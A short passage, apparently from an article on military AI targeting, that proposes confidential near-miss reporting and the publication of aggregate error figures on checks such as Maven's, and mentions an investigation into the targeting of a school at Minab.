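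A confidential system for reporting near misses would add cases that no audit anticipates. NASA has run one for American aviation since 1976, and pilots who report their own mistakes receive some protection from penalties. A military version couldn't produce an error rate, because nobody would know how many incidents went unreported, but it could reveal that analysts in several commands had seen the same false output.

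A military could publish totals from all this without naming a target or describing how a check works. It would still have reasons to hesitate, because a figure showing, for example, that a check misses a quarter of errors would be useful to both enemies and critics. Legislators with security clearance could see the figures first. For Minab, the unreleased investigation may already show whether anyone requested the image comparison, whether target vetting took place, and whether the people who approved the school as a target believed that Maven had checked it.
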